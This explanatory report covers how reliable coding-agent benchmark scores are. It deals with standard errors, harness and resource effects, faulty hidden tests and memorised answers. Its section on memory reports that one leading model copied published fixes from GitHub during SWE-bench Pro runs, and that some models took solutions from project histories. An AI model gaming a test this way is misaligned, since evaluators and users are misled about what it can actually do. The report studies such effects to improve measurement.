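GLM-5.1 scored 58.4%, with a standard error of √(0.584 × 0.416 / 731) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. About 95% of samples of tasks give a score within two standard errors of the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of such tasks. For GLM-5.1, that long-run score could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 62%.

GPT-5.4's 57.7% also has a standard error of 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, √(1.82² + 1.83²), or about 2.6 points. The 0.7-point lead is about a quarter of that. If the two models were equally good, a gap of five tasks or more in either direction would occur about four times in five.

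On this benchmark, a lead has to reach about 5 points to exceed two standard errors. In Z.ai's June results, the 7.1-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 is well above that threshold, but the 3.5-point gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is below it. The SWE-bench team's February comparison used only 500 tasks, so its standard errors are slightly larger. Of the ten models Willison listed from that comparison, only the last two, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were more than two standard errors behind the leader. MiniMax M2.5 was one point behind and effectively tied with the leader.

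### Comparing two models task by task

Both models attempted the same tasks, but the calculation so far treats their scores as if they came from separate tests. Many of the tasks are easy for both models or hard for both, and only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails are evidence about which is better.

Suppose GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 disagreed on 73 of the 731 tasks. A five-task lead would then mean that GLM-5.1 alone solved 39 tasks and GPT-5.4 alone solved 34. The standard error of the difference is now roughly the square root of the number of disagreements, divided by the number of tasks:

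```
√73 / 731 = 0.012, or 1.2 points
```

That is less than half the earlier figure, but still larger than the lead. Another way to see this is to imagine tossing a fair coin 73 times. The split would be at least as uneven as 39 to 34 nearly two-thirds of the time.

The gain in precision depends on the figure of 73 disagreements, which is an assumption. If the two models' successes were independent, they would disagree on about 356 tasks, and the standard error would return to 2.6 points. A table of percentages doesn't show how often the models disagree, so a reader needs each model's result on every task. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends comparing outcomes item by item for the same reason. Even with paired results, it would take about 8,000 tasks for a 0.7-point lead to exceed two standard errors, assuming the models still disagreed on a tenth of them, and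 without pairing it would take about 40,000.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark, kept 642 of its tasks, and ran Kimi K3 on them in three harnesses (mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode). K3 scored 1.6 points higher in mini-SWE-agent than in Pi, with 20 tasks solved only in mini-SWE-agent and 10 only in Pi. It scored 1.7 points higher in OpenCode than in Pi, with 17 tasks solved only in OpenCode and 6 only in Pi. The two gaps are almost the same size, but a split as uneven as the first would occur by luck about 10% of the time, and one as uneven as the second only about 3% of the time. Even the second result is not very strong evidence, because it was the only one of six such comparisons, across K3 and GLM-5.3, to pass the usual 5% threshold, and the chance of getting a result that extreme by luck in six tries is roughly one in six.

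A small lead is stronger evidence of a real difference when both models score near 100%, because their results can differ on only a few tasks. On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the tasks and Kimi K3 resolved 97.5%. Opus 5 failed 4 tasks and K3 failed 16, so their results differed on at most 20. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur by chance only about once in 85 trials, and the chance would be even smaller if they differed on fewer tasks. This lead of 1.9 points is therefore probably not just luck. But Opus 5 ran in Claude Code and K3 in mini-SWE-agent, so the lead may come partly from the harness rather than the model.

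### What the standard error leaves out

A model that attempts the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at "temperature 0", a setting meant to remove chance from a model's choice of words.

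The standard error already includes much of this luck, because the formula doesn't distinguish an unlucky task from an unlucky attempt. Averaging ten runs, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2.6, reduces the error from the attempts but not the error from the choice of tasks. A single run can't reveal anything that shifts results on all the tasks together. For example, Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers slow down in heavy traffic, but they haven't measured the size of this effect.

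The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated, but SWE-bench Pro's public tasks come from only 11 repositories, an average of about 66 each. A model that knows one repository well will tend to do well on many of its tasks, so 66 tasks from one repository give less information about the model's overall ability than 66 from different repositories. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1) × r), where m is the number of tasks per repository and r is the correlation between results within a repository, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. If r were only 0.05, GLM-5.1's standard error would roughly double, from 1.8 points to 3.8.

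Verified is even more concentrated. Nearly half its tasks come from Django, so by calculation it has only about as much variety as four projects of equal size. Comparing two models task by task reduces the problem, because a difficult project is difficult for both, but it doesn't help if one model is better at Django tasks than the other.

### The same model in different harnesses

More tasks would shrink the standard error but would not remove differences in how evaluators run the models. The most studied of these is the choice of harness. Dan and colleagues' three harnesses differ mainly in their tools. Mini-SWE-agent offers a single command line and stops any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit. The gap between a model's scores with its best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3,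 and 7.5 for Inkling, another open-weight model. No fixed correction for the harness would suit all three. GLM-5.3 and K3 also solved nearly every task, so the harness could make little difference to their scores.

The harness made a larger difference with older models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% on Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% in the more elaborate SWE-agent. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.9% and 72.4% in the same two harnesses. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.2% in Google's own set-up. Newer models seem to depend less on the harness, although these scores come from separate runs and something else may have changed between them.

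The same model can appear several times on a leaderboard with slightly different scores. In a top ten for Terminal-Bench 2.0 compiled by Snorkel AI, a company that supplies AI training data, GPT-5.5 holds first, third and fourth place using three different harnesses, scoring 84.7%, 83.1% and 82.2%. Each score has a 95% interval of about two points either way, so the order could easily change in a rerun.

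The harness can affect how much text a model reads and writes far more than it affects the score. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two Chinese models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The score of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus varied by 2 points and that of MiniMax M2.5 by 8, but with so few tasks, even the 8-point difference could be due to chance. The number of tokens (word fragments) read and written per solved task varied about fortyfold, though some of that gap may come from the way each harness counts tokens.

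The model still matters. *Position* (2026), a paper on the faults of coding benchmarks, cites work by Fan and colleagues in which changing the model inside a fixed harness multiplied the resolve rate by two or three. In Dan and colleagues' runs, the choice of model explained about nine times as much of the variation in results as the choice of harness. But when scores are close, as they usually are at the top of a leaderboard, the harness can decide which model ranks first.

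Instructions are easier to test separately, because an evaluator can change only the prompt. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of how coding harnesses work, cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which telling the model to write more or fewer tests moved results by at most 2.6 points. Some models are more sensitive to wording in other subjects. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran its mathematics tests with a prompt recommended by Z.ai, which did little more than tell the model how to lay out its answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

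### Tokens, effort, time and memory

Caps on cost or tokens can change scores more than any other factor discussed here. Under Scale AI's $2 cap on SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 scored 16 points lower and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25 points lower. A dollar cap buys less text from a more expensive model, and a token cap is tighter for a model that writes more. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and Sonnet 5 sometimes reached its limit partway through a task.

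Evaluators also choose a model's reasoning effort, and more effort can lower the score. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on the failures of AI agents, reports that higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents on many benchmarks. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a different setting by adding a few points. Some harnesses also adjust the setting themselves, as Epoch AI notes, so the evaluator sometimes doesn't know what it was.

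A time limit could account for a two-point lead. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash hit that limit 78 times. In 65 of those cases, the unfinished patch passed anyway. More time could therefore have gained the model at most 13 tasks, or 2 points, which equals its gap to GPT-6 Astra (94.9% against 96.9%).

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports the most careful experiment on computing resources. Anthropic's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different settings for memory and processing power, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same. In the strictest setting, the system shut down a task's container (the isolated environment in which the model works) as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. The loosest setting had no cap, and the model scored 6 points higher there than in the strictest.

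The gain came in two stages. Up to three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. The share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly moved, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points because the model began to solve tasks it could not solve before.

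One of those tasks involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, and on a small machine they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. Both approaches can succeed when the memory limit is loose, but a tight limit favours the second, so the size of the machine can change which AI model wins.

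The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 tasks, each attempted ten times, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic concludes that leads below 3 points "deserve skepticism" until evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. This applies to its own models' narrow leads too. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. Every task in that version has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach.

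### Refusals and second chances

Once time and memory problems are excluded, most of the remaining errors on Terminal-Bench 4.0 come from models that exceed their output allowance or refuse the task. A refusal normally counts as a failure, though it reflects a company's safety rules rather than the model's programming skill. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. These versions give a better measure of what the models can do, but ordinary customers can't buy them.

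If a service instead hands a refused task to a second model, the score reflects the work of both models. Suppose a model refuses 15 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks and the second model solves 9 of them. The reported score rises by 1.2 points, more than GLM-5.1's lead in April, without any change in the first model.

Extra attempts raise a score if someone can pick out the good one. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten agents in which making several attempts did not reliably help, because the agents couldn't tell which attempt had worked. An evaluator who can see the grades can tell. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, as Bjarnason and colleagues found, the best of five complete runs will on average be 1.7 points above the mean of the five, so a lab that published only its best run would raise its reported score by about that much.

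Rules for retrying failed attempts are a milder form of the same thing. In their harness comparison, Dan and colleagues retried once any attempt that timed out or crashed without passing. They applied this rule to every model and harness, so it should not have favoured any of them. The same rule would give one side of a comparison a hidden advantage if it applied only to that side.

### When the developer and an outsider get different numbers

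All these factors can differ at once when a developer and an outside evaluator run the same model. The results then range from near agreement to a gap of almost 25 points:

| Model | Benchmark | Developer's score | Outside score | Who ran the outside test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7% | 67% | Artificial Analysis | +1.3 |
| Kimi K3 | DeepSWE | 67.5% | 67.3% | DeepSWE's official leaderboard | −0.2 |
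| Claude Opus 4.7 | SWE-bench Verified | 87.6% | 83% | Epoch AI | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | SWE-bench Verified | 57.6% | 33% | Epoch AI | −24.6 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is unusual because the outside tester's score is higher than Moonshot AI's own. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 reports the score in a 2026 column, *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (roughly, "K3.1 Pro, with one hand tied, still thrashes GPT-6 Astra"). It says the model's 67% was the highest score Artificial Analysis had recorded on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The column plainly favors the model, but the figure is plausible, since Artificial Analysis does include that test in its index. In Moonshot AI's own table, K3.1 Pro is second, 0.7 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. A shift of about one point was enough to move it from second to first, so neither ranking is good evidence that one of the two models is better.

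When an outside evaluator's score is lower than the developer's, the developer may have tuned the harness to its model, or the evaluator may have set the model up badly. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked its setup by first reproducing Z.ai's published results on a science test and a mathematics test. This ruled out a faulty installation, so CAISI could attribute its generally low scores on SWE-bench Verified to its own prompt, harness and token budget.

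### What a score has to state

*Position* asks leaderboards to require the model, the harness version, the computing environment and the version of the dataset with every entry. The experiments above suggest a somewhat longer list:

- **The benchmark's version and the number of tasks attempted.** Epoch AI points out that OpenAI ran only 477 of Verified's 500 tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical problems. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.
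- **The exact model and its reasoning effort**, with the treatment of refusals and the name of any substitute model.
- **The harness, its version and the instructions.**
- **The limits on tokens, cost, time and memory**, and what happens when a model exceeds them. Anthropic wants benchmarks to give two memory figures, the amount guaranteed to each task and the amount at which the system shuts the task down.
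- **Access to the internet and to the project's later history.** When Cursor, which makes a coding tool, closed off both on SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.
- **The number of attempts and complete runs**, and how the evaluator chose among them.
- **The standard error and the result on every task**, so that others can make a paired comparison.

Scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable if they come from different versions. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks for version 2.1, using work by Z.ai for 11 of the fixes, and some tasks that no model had solved became solvable. Its version numbers now indicate how to treat old results. If the first digit changes, evaluators must run the models again. If the second changes, they need only regrade the old patches, and if the third changes, the old scores still stand.

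Dan and colleagues meet nearly every requirement on the list. They report that Kimi K3 scored 97.5% on 642 tasks, with a 95% interval from 96.0% to 98.5%, at maximum reasoning effort in mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6. K3 had 50 minutes per task, no cap on steps or cost, and no internet connection except to the model itself. They are also releasing the grade for every task in every run.

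## How often do the tests grade correct code wrong, or wrong code correct?

Hidden tests often reject correct patches (*false fails*) and accept wrong or incomplete ones (*false passes*). In 2026, engineers working for OpenAI found serious faults in at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and about 30% of those in SWE-bench Pro. Other researchers estimate that 11% to 20% of patches that pass on Verified are wrong. Errors this large can change leaderboard rankings, but there is little sign that they favour Chinese or Western labs.

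### Four faults, with an example of each

Some tests require a detail that the issue never mentions. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. In the Verified task pylint-4551, a user asks for pyreverse to show type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The person who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and OpenAI points out that the project's test file imports that function by name. A correct solution without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test runs.

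The unstated detail can be much smaller. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task about the maximum length of a username field. The test passes only if Django stores the limit as the number 255. Many models failed because they stored it as the text "255", even though this produces exactly the same web page.

Other tests check behaviour that the task doesn't ask for. The issue in sympy-18199 reports that a function in SymPy, an algebra program, misses the root zero when solving a certain kind of equation. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other reported problems with the same function, and its tests cover all three, but the model is given only the report about zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

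A test can also check too little. One SWE-bench Pro task is to add a cache, a store of recent results, to a program called Flipt. Dan and colleagues found that the tests cover only error handling. A cache that never saves or finds anything would pass.

Finally, the task description can mislead. In pylint-4661, a user asks Pylint to stop keeping its data in a folder of its own and to follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share`. The tests instead require the folder for caches. None of the top 30 submissions on Verified solved this task. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the test, all 30 patches passed, although the loosened test would also accept some folders that the standard doesn't allow.

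### OpenAI's audits of Verified and Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI reviewed the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). We calculate that 49 had tests that were too strict about details, 26 had tests for behaviour that wasn't requested, and 7 had other problems.

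The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share may be higher, because the engineers did not review the other 362. The fault rate among those is probably far below 59%, since o3 solved them consistently, which is hard to do when tests reject correct answers.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it retracted that recommendation in July, after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 of them. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways:

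- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run the tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. This review judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarises the two results as "~30%". The reviews differed most on how often the main fault was tests that check too little. This was the case in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

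The true figure could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, or lower, because the reviewers saw only tasks it had flagged as suspicious. OpenAI also had a possible motive to find fault with Pro, since Claude models had ranked ahead of its own on that benchmark in June.

Scale AI, which built Pro and had no such motive, found much the same. For their repaired version, Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on the benchmark, and they changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks:

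| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away part of the answer | 18 | 4 |
| Faulty grading software or test environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them were broken. Many repairs only tidied the grading software, for example by making it run just the relevant tests instead of a project's whole collection. The first three rows match OpenAI's categories most closely and total 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark.

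Some grading faults lowered models' scores. In one Flipt task, a correct patch has to update a sample settings file that the hidden tests also change. The old grading script could not combine the two edits, so it failed the patch. Faults like this one wrongly failed a combined 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3.

### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how much SWE-bench misses by leaving out the test files that a pull request didn't change. They ran each project's full set of tests on patches from three coding tools, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified failed the full set.

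They then looked for errors that the projects' own tests would miss. A language model wrote extra tests meant to give different results on a tool's patch and the gold patch, and it succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not necessarily an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. In one case, SymPy was rejecting ordinary coordinates as imaginary numbers when a setting was off. The tool's patch disabled the check when the setting was off, so it also let actual imaginary numbers through. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, which adds about 6 points to a tool's score.

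Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, got a higher figure by using more thorough tests. They had a language model write tests for code near the fix that the existing tests never ran. The model then wrote subtly wrong versions of the gold patch that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the top 30 submissions on Verified, and the average score fell by 14.6 points.

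Stricter tests can also fail correct code. Yu and colleagues checked their new tests by hand, found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks were too closely tied to the gold patch, and corrected them. Leaving out those 53 tasks entirely reduces the rejections to 1,683, or about 15% of the passing patches. Of 100 rejected patches they examined, 47 had wrong logic, and another 35 fixed the main case but missed unusual ones.

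It can be hard to tell whether a test is fair. In django-10973, Django must pass a database password to another program as text. The gold patch first converts the password to text, in case someone has entered it as a number. Twenty-five patches skip that step, and Yu and colleagues count them as wrong. But the task, as they summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so a developer could reasonably object that the new test checks for an unstated requirement.

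Regrading also changes the rankings. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier project with some of the same authors as *SWE-ABS*, used new tests and a better parser for test results. These exposed 169 wrong patches on Verified and changed 11 of 45 rankings. The *SWE-ABS* tests changed the positions of all the top 30 submissions, but those had started within 8.4 points of each other, so even modest corrections would have reordered many of them.

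### Correct patches that fail

False fails are harder to prove, because a patch that fails a strict test may also be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu first gave each task's description and tests to two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task's tests as too strict only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks whose status was already known, they caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

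The two models flagged 117 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 public Pro tasks (35%). On average, the top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the others. The models flagged harder tasks more often, but that does not explain the gap. Among tasks that an engineer should finish in under 15 minutes, the submissions solved 41% of the flagged tasks and 93% of the others.

In the second step, Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the unfair requirements in the flagged Verified tasks. The researchers then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so the researchers also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. After that, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference suggests that many of the original failures were unfair, but some of the 61% are probably wrong patches that passed only because the tests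 were looser.

If every newly passing patch counted as solved, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 points. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lower the average score by 14.6 points. The two corrections move scores in opposite directions, and neither study applied both, so a reported score of 75% might be roughly right even though many of the individual grades behind it are wrong.

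### Why the estimates run from 4% to 59%

Estimates of how often Verified's tests are unfair differ widely:

| Who checked | What they checked | Faulty | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 tasks that five leading systems all failed | 14 (35%) | 5–10%, estimated |
| OpenAI | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 82 (59.4%) | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 tasks | 117 (23%) | 23% |
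| METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) | 31 patches covering 27 issues | 1 issue (3.7%) | Not estimated |

Most of the gap between 59% and 5–10% comes from how the auditors chose their tasks. OpenAI's 59% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. Brand and Denain also found a high rate, 35%, among the hardest tasks, but they estimated the rate for the whole benchmark. They got 6% by applying the 35% to all the tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, and 10% by also including tasks that only one or two of them had solved.

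If Brand and Denain's 35% held for OpenAI's 138 tasks, 48 would be faulty, or just under 10% of the benchmark. OpenAI found 16%. The remaining difference may come from closer inspection, since OpenAI had at least six engineers on each task. Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict, so leniency doesn't seem to explain it. For example, they counted a task as faulty because its issue mentioned negative hours while its tests also checked negative minutes.

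Aggarwal and Hu's 23% is higher partly because they used a broader definition. They count a task as too strict if at least one reasonable correct fix would fail, even if most programmers would write one that passes.

In its study of whether project maintainers would accept AI-written patches, METR also asked them about a small set of patches to see how often the automatic grader had rejected a valid one. This had happened for one of 27 issues. Unfair tests don't always cause a false fail, because the model's fix may also be wrong, or a maintainer may reject a working patch for poor style. With so few issues, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

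Auditors have mostly looked at suspicious tasks because checking every task is expensive. Human review requires about $100 and one hour of work per task, according to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026). Aggarwal and Hu's two AI judges cost $94 in total for more than 1,300 tasks. Newer benchmarks need checking too. In *TestJack* (2026), an automated audit found underspecified instructions in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks.

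### How can a model score 80% if 30% of the tasks are broken?

By July 2026, the best score on Pro's public tasks had reached 80.3%, according to OpenAI. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task would have scored only 70%. The rest must have come from broken tasks:

```
Solved:  80.3% of 731           = 587 tasks
Sound:   70% of 731             = 512 tasks
Broken:  731 − 512              = 219 tasks
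Solved broken tasks, at least:  587 − 512 = 75, or 34% of 219
```

If 200 tasks are broken, as the agent-assisted review counted, the model must have passed at least 56 of them (28%). If 249 are broken, as the engineers counted, it must have passed at least 105 (42%). Both minimums assume that the model solved every sound task. If it solved only 90% of those, it must have passed more than half of the broken ones.

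Weak tests explain part of this, because a task whose tests check too little counts as broken but is easy to pass. The engineers put about 69 tasks in that group. If the model passed all of them, it would still need to have passed 36 of the other 180 broken tasks, or 20%. The same calculation with the agent-assisted review's figures gives 15%.

**Good guesses** could explain much of the remainder. A test may require one of several reasonable details, and a model that follows the conventions of the surrounding code will often choose the right one. The top submissions on Verified solved 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as too strict, so a pass rate of 15% or 20% on such tasks in Pro would not be surprising. However, some of the passes on Verified may have come from memory.

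Wrong labels could also partly explain how the model passed so many tasks that OpenAI called broken. Dan and colleagues' engineers reviewed 200 tasks flagged by AI audits and rejected the complaint for 45 of them. If a fifth of OpenAI's 219 broken tasks were sound, the model would need to have passed at least 31 of the remaining broken tasks instead of 75.

Copying can have a larger effect than any of these. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost tasks are worth 15.6 points, more than the full amount by which the 80.3% score exceeds 70%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' histories. How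 much copying contributed to the 80.3% score depends on what the system that earned it could access during the test.

Remembering the published fix from training would help most on tasks with overly strict tests, because the fix contains details that the tests require but the issue leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also tested models directly for memorised answers and found fewer and milder cases on Pro than on Verified.

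Repairing a task is a good way to find out whether it was broken. One Pro task asks a model to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions were to keep names exactly as the system returned them, but the hidden test required "Sample" for an application stored as "Sample.app". None of the AI systems that Dan and colleagues ran on the original task solved it, but after they added the missing rule, all five systems they tried did. Dan and colleagues give figures for 27 such repairs. For 18 of them, every system had failed the original task, so neither guessing nor memory had been enough to solve it.

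When a model passes a task, it is harder to tell whether it guessed the unstated details or remembered them. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for these details, once with only the issue and once with access to the code as well. A model that needs the code is probably working the details out, while one that doesn't may be remembering them. They have not yet run this experiment.

If the 82 tasks OpenAI judged faulty were the only faulty ones in Verified, a system could score 83.6% by passing the other 418. The best score in February, 80.9%, was below that, but *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97.0% by September 1. That system must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. Weak tests can't explain this, because at least 75 of the 82 have faults that make them harder to pass. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain so many passes.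 Some of the tasks may have been fairer than OpenAI's engineers thought, and newer models may be better at working out a project's conventions. But where a test requires an arbitrary name, it seems more likely that the model remembered or copied it.

### Do the faults favour Chinese or Western labs?

The best evidence on false passes comes from the SWE-bench team's "Bash Only" comparison, which runs every model in the same harness. Yu and colleagues regraded those results with their stronger tests. Among models that had originally scored above 50%, the calculated average loss was 16.6 points for the five Chinese models (Kimi K2 Thinking, MiniMax M2, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.5) and 16.1 points for the 15 Western models. The Chinese models started with lower scores, so they lost a slightly larger share of their passes, 28% against 25%. The strongest Western models lost the smallest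 shares, so some of that difference may reflect how capable the models were. All of these models are from 2025, and newer ones might differ.

Another comparison covers both kinds of error. The Lingxi harness appears twice in the SWE-bench Verified top 30, once with Claude Sonnet 4 and once with Kimi K2. Under stronger tests, the Claude version's score fell by 14.0 points and the Kimi version's by 13.6. Under looser tests, the Claude version passed 37 more tasks and the Kimi version passed 34 more.

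ByteDance's coding agent TRAE, running the company's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from first place to fifth under Yu and colleagues' stronger tests. In Aggarwal and Hu's slightly later ranking, it rose from third to first when they loosened the strict tests. Citing only one of these results could make the system look overrated or underrated.

The audits could have a small bias towards Western models. OpenAI chose which Verified tasks to review by looking at o3's failures, and Dan and colleagues searched for unfair tests partly by studying failed attempts by Claude and GPT models only. An unfair test that mainly affected Chinese models would have been less likely to be noticed, although Dan and colleagues also compared every task's instructions with its tests without looking at any model's work. Any remaining bias can't have lowered the best Chinese model's score much, since Kimi K3 solved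 nearly all of the repaired tasks.

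## How much of a score is memory of the answers?

Models have memorised some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified. In the models researchers have tested, familiarity with the benchmark seems to add between 4 and 16 points to the score, though some of that probably comes from task difficulty, which the tests can't separate from memory. Outright recall looks rarer on SWE-bench Pro, but some models have gained 7 points or more there by finding the published fix while they worked. No study was designed to compare how much Chinese and Western models rely on memory, but two studies include both, and neither gives evidence that Chinese models rely on it more.

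A score can rise in three ways that are easy to confuse:

- **The model saw the task or its fix in training.** A model trained on Django's current code has read the repaired username check and may be able to reproduce it. That is no help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.
- **The model practised on many similar tasks.** It gets better at this kind of work, but the improvement may not carry over to work that looks different.
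- **The model found the answer during the run.** The published fix may still be in the test environment, or on a website that the model can reach. The gain disappears once the evaluator closes off access, and it is no evidence of skill at writing code.

*Contamination* means the first of these, and researchers can rarely observe it directly because developers seldom publish their training data. *AgentSeal* checks whether SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and fixes appear in public code, but notes that finding them there does not prove that any model memorised them.

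### Reciting the fix

In OpenAI's February 2026 test, GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task in Verified. GPT-5 had the gold patch and the tests, and it could change its approach after each reply over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed about the task beyond what the questions contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

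Gemini 3 Flash produced the clearest case. Given only the label django__django-11099, it reproduced Django's username fix, with the right file, the right line numbers and the merged pattern in both validators. It got one detail of the bug report wrong. Grosse had suggested `\A` and `\Z`, but Gemini's version included only `\Z`, which is what Django merged.

GPT-5.2 received the label of another Django task and part of its title, about a login function that shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and gave the exact condition Django had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the new lines too early in the function, before Django looks for the username under a custom field. There they would block some logins on sites that identify users by, for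 example, an email address.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy word for word. This is weaker evidence of memorization, because those lines are in the old code that any model can read while it works on the task. The gold patch deletes them.

The results of a small follow-up fit this reading. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine tasks, including these three, five times each in separate sessions. On the two Django tasks, the model wrote the same patch every time, in under six seconds and without reasoning first. A two-line fix leaves little room for variety, but the patches also fitted Django's code even though the model had seen only the issue, which is hard to explain without memory. On the Astropy task, the model reasoned through the problem and wrote different patches.

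OpenAI published examples of memorised tasks but no count. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They showed each Verified issue to a model piece by piece, without any code, while human experts looked in its responses for correct details that the prompt had not yet given. Every model tested produced such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and details of the patch or its tests on more than 18%.

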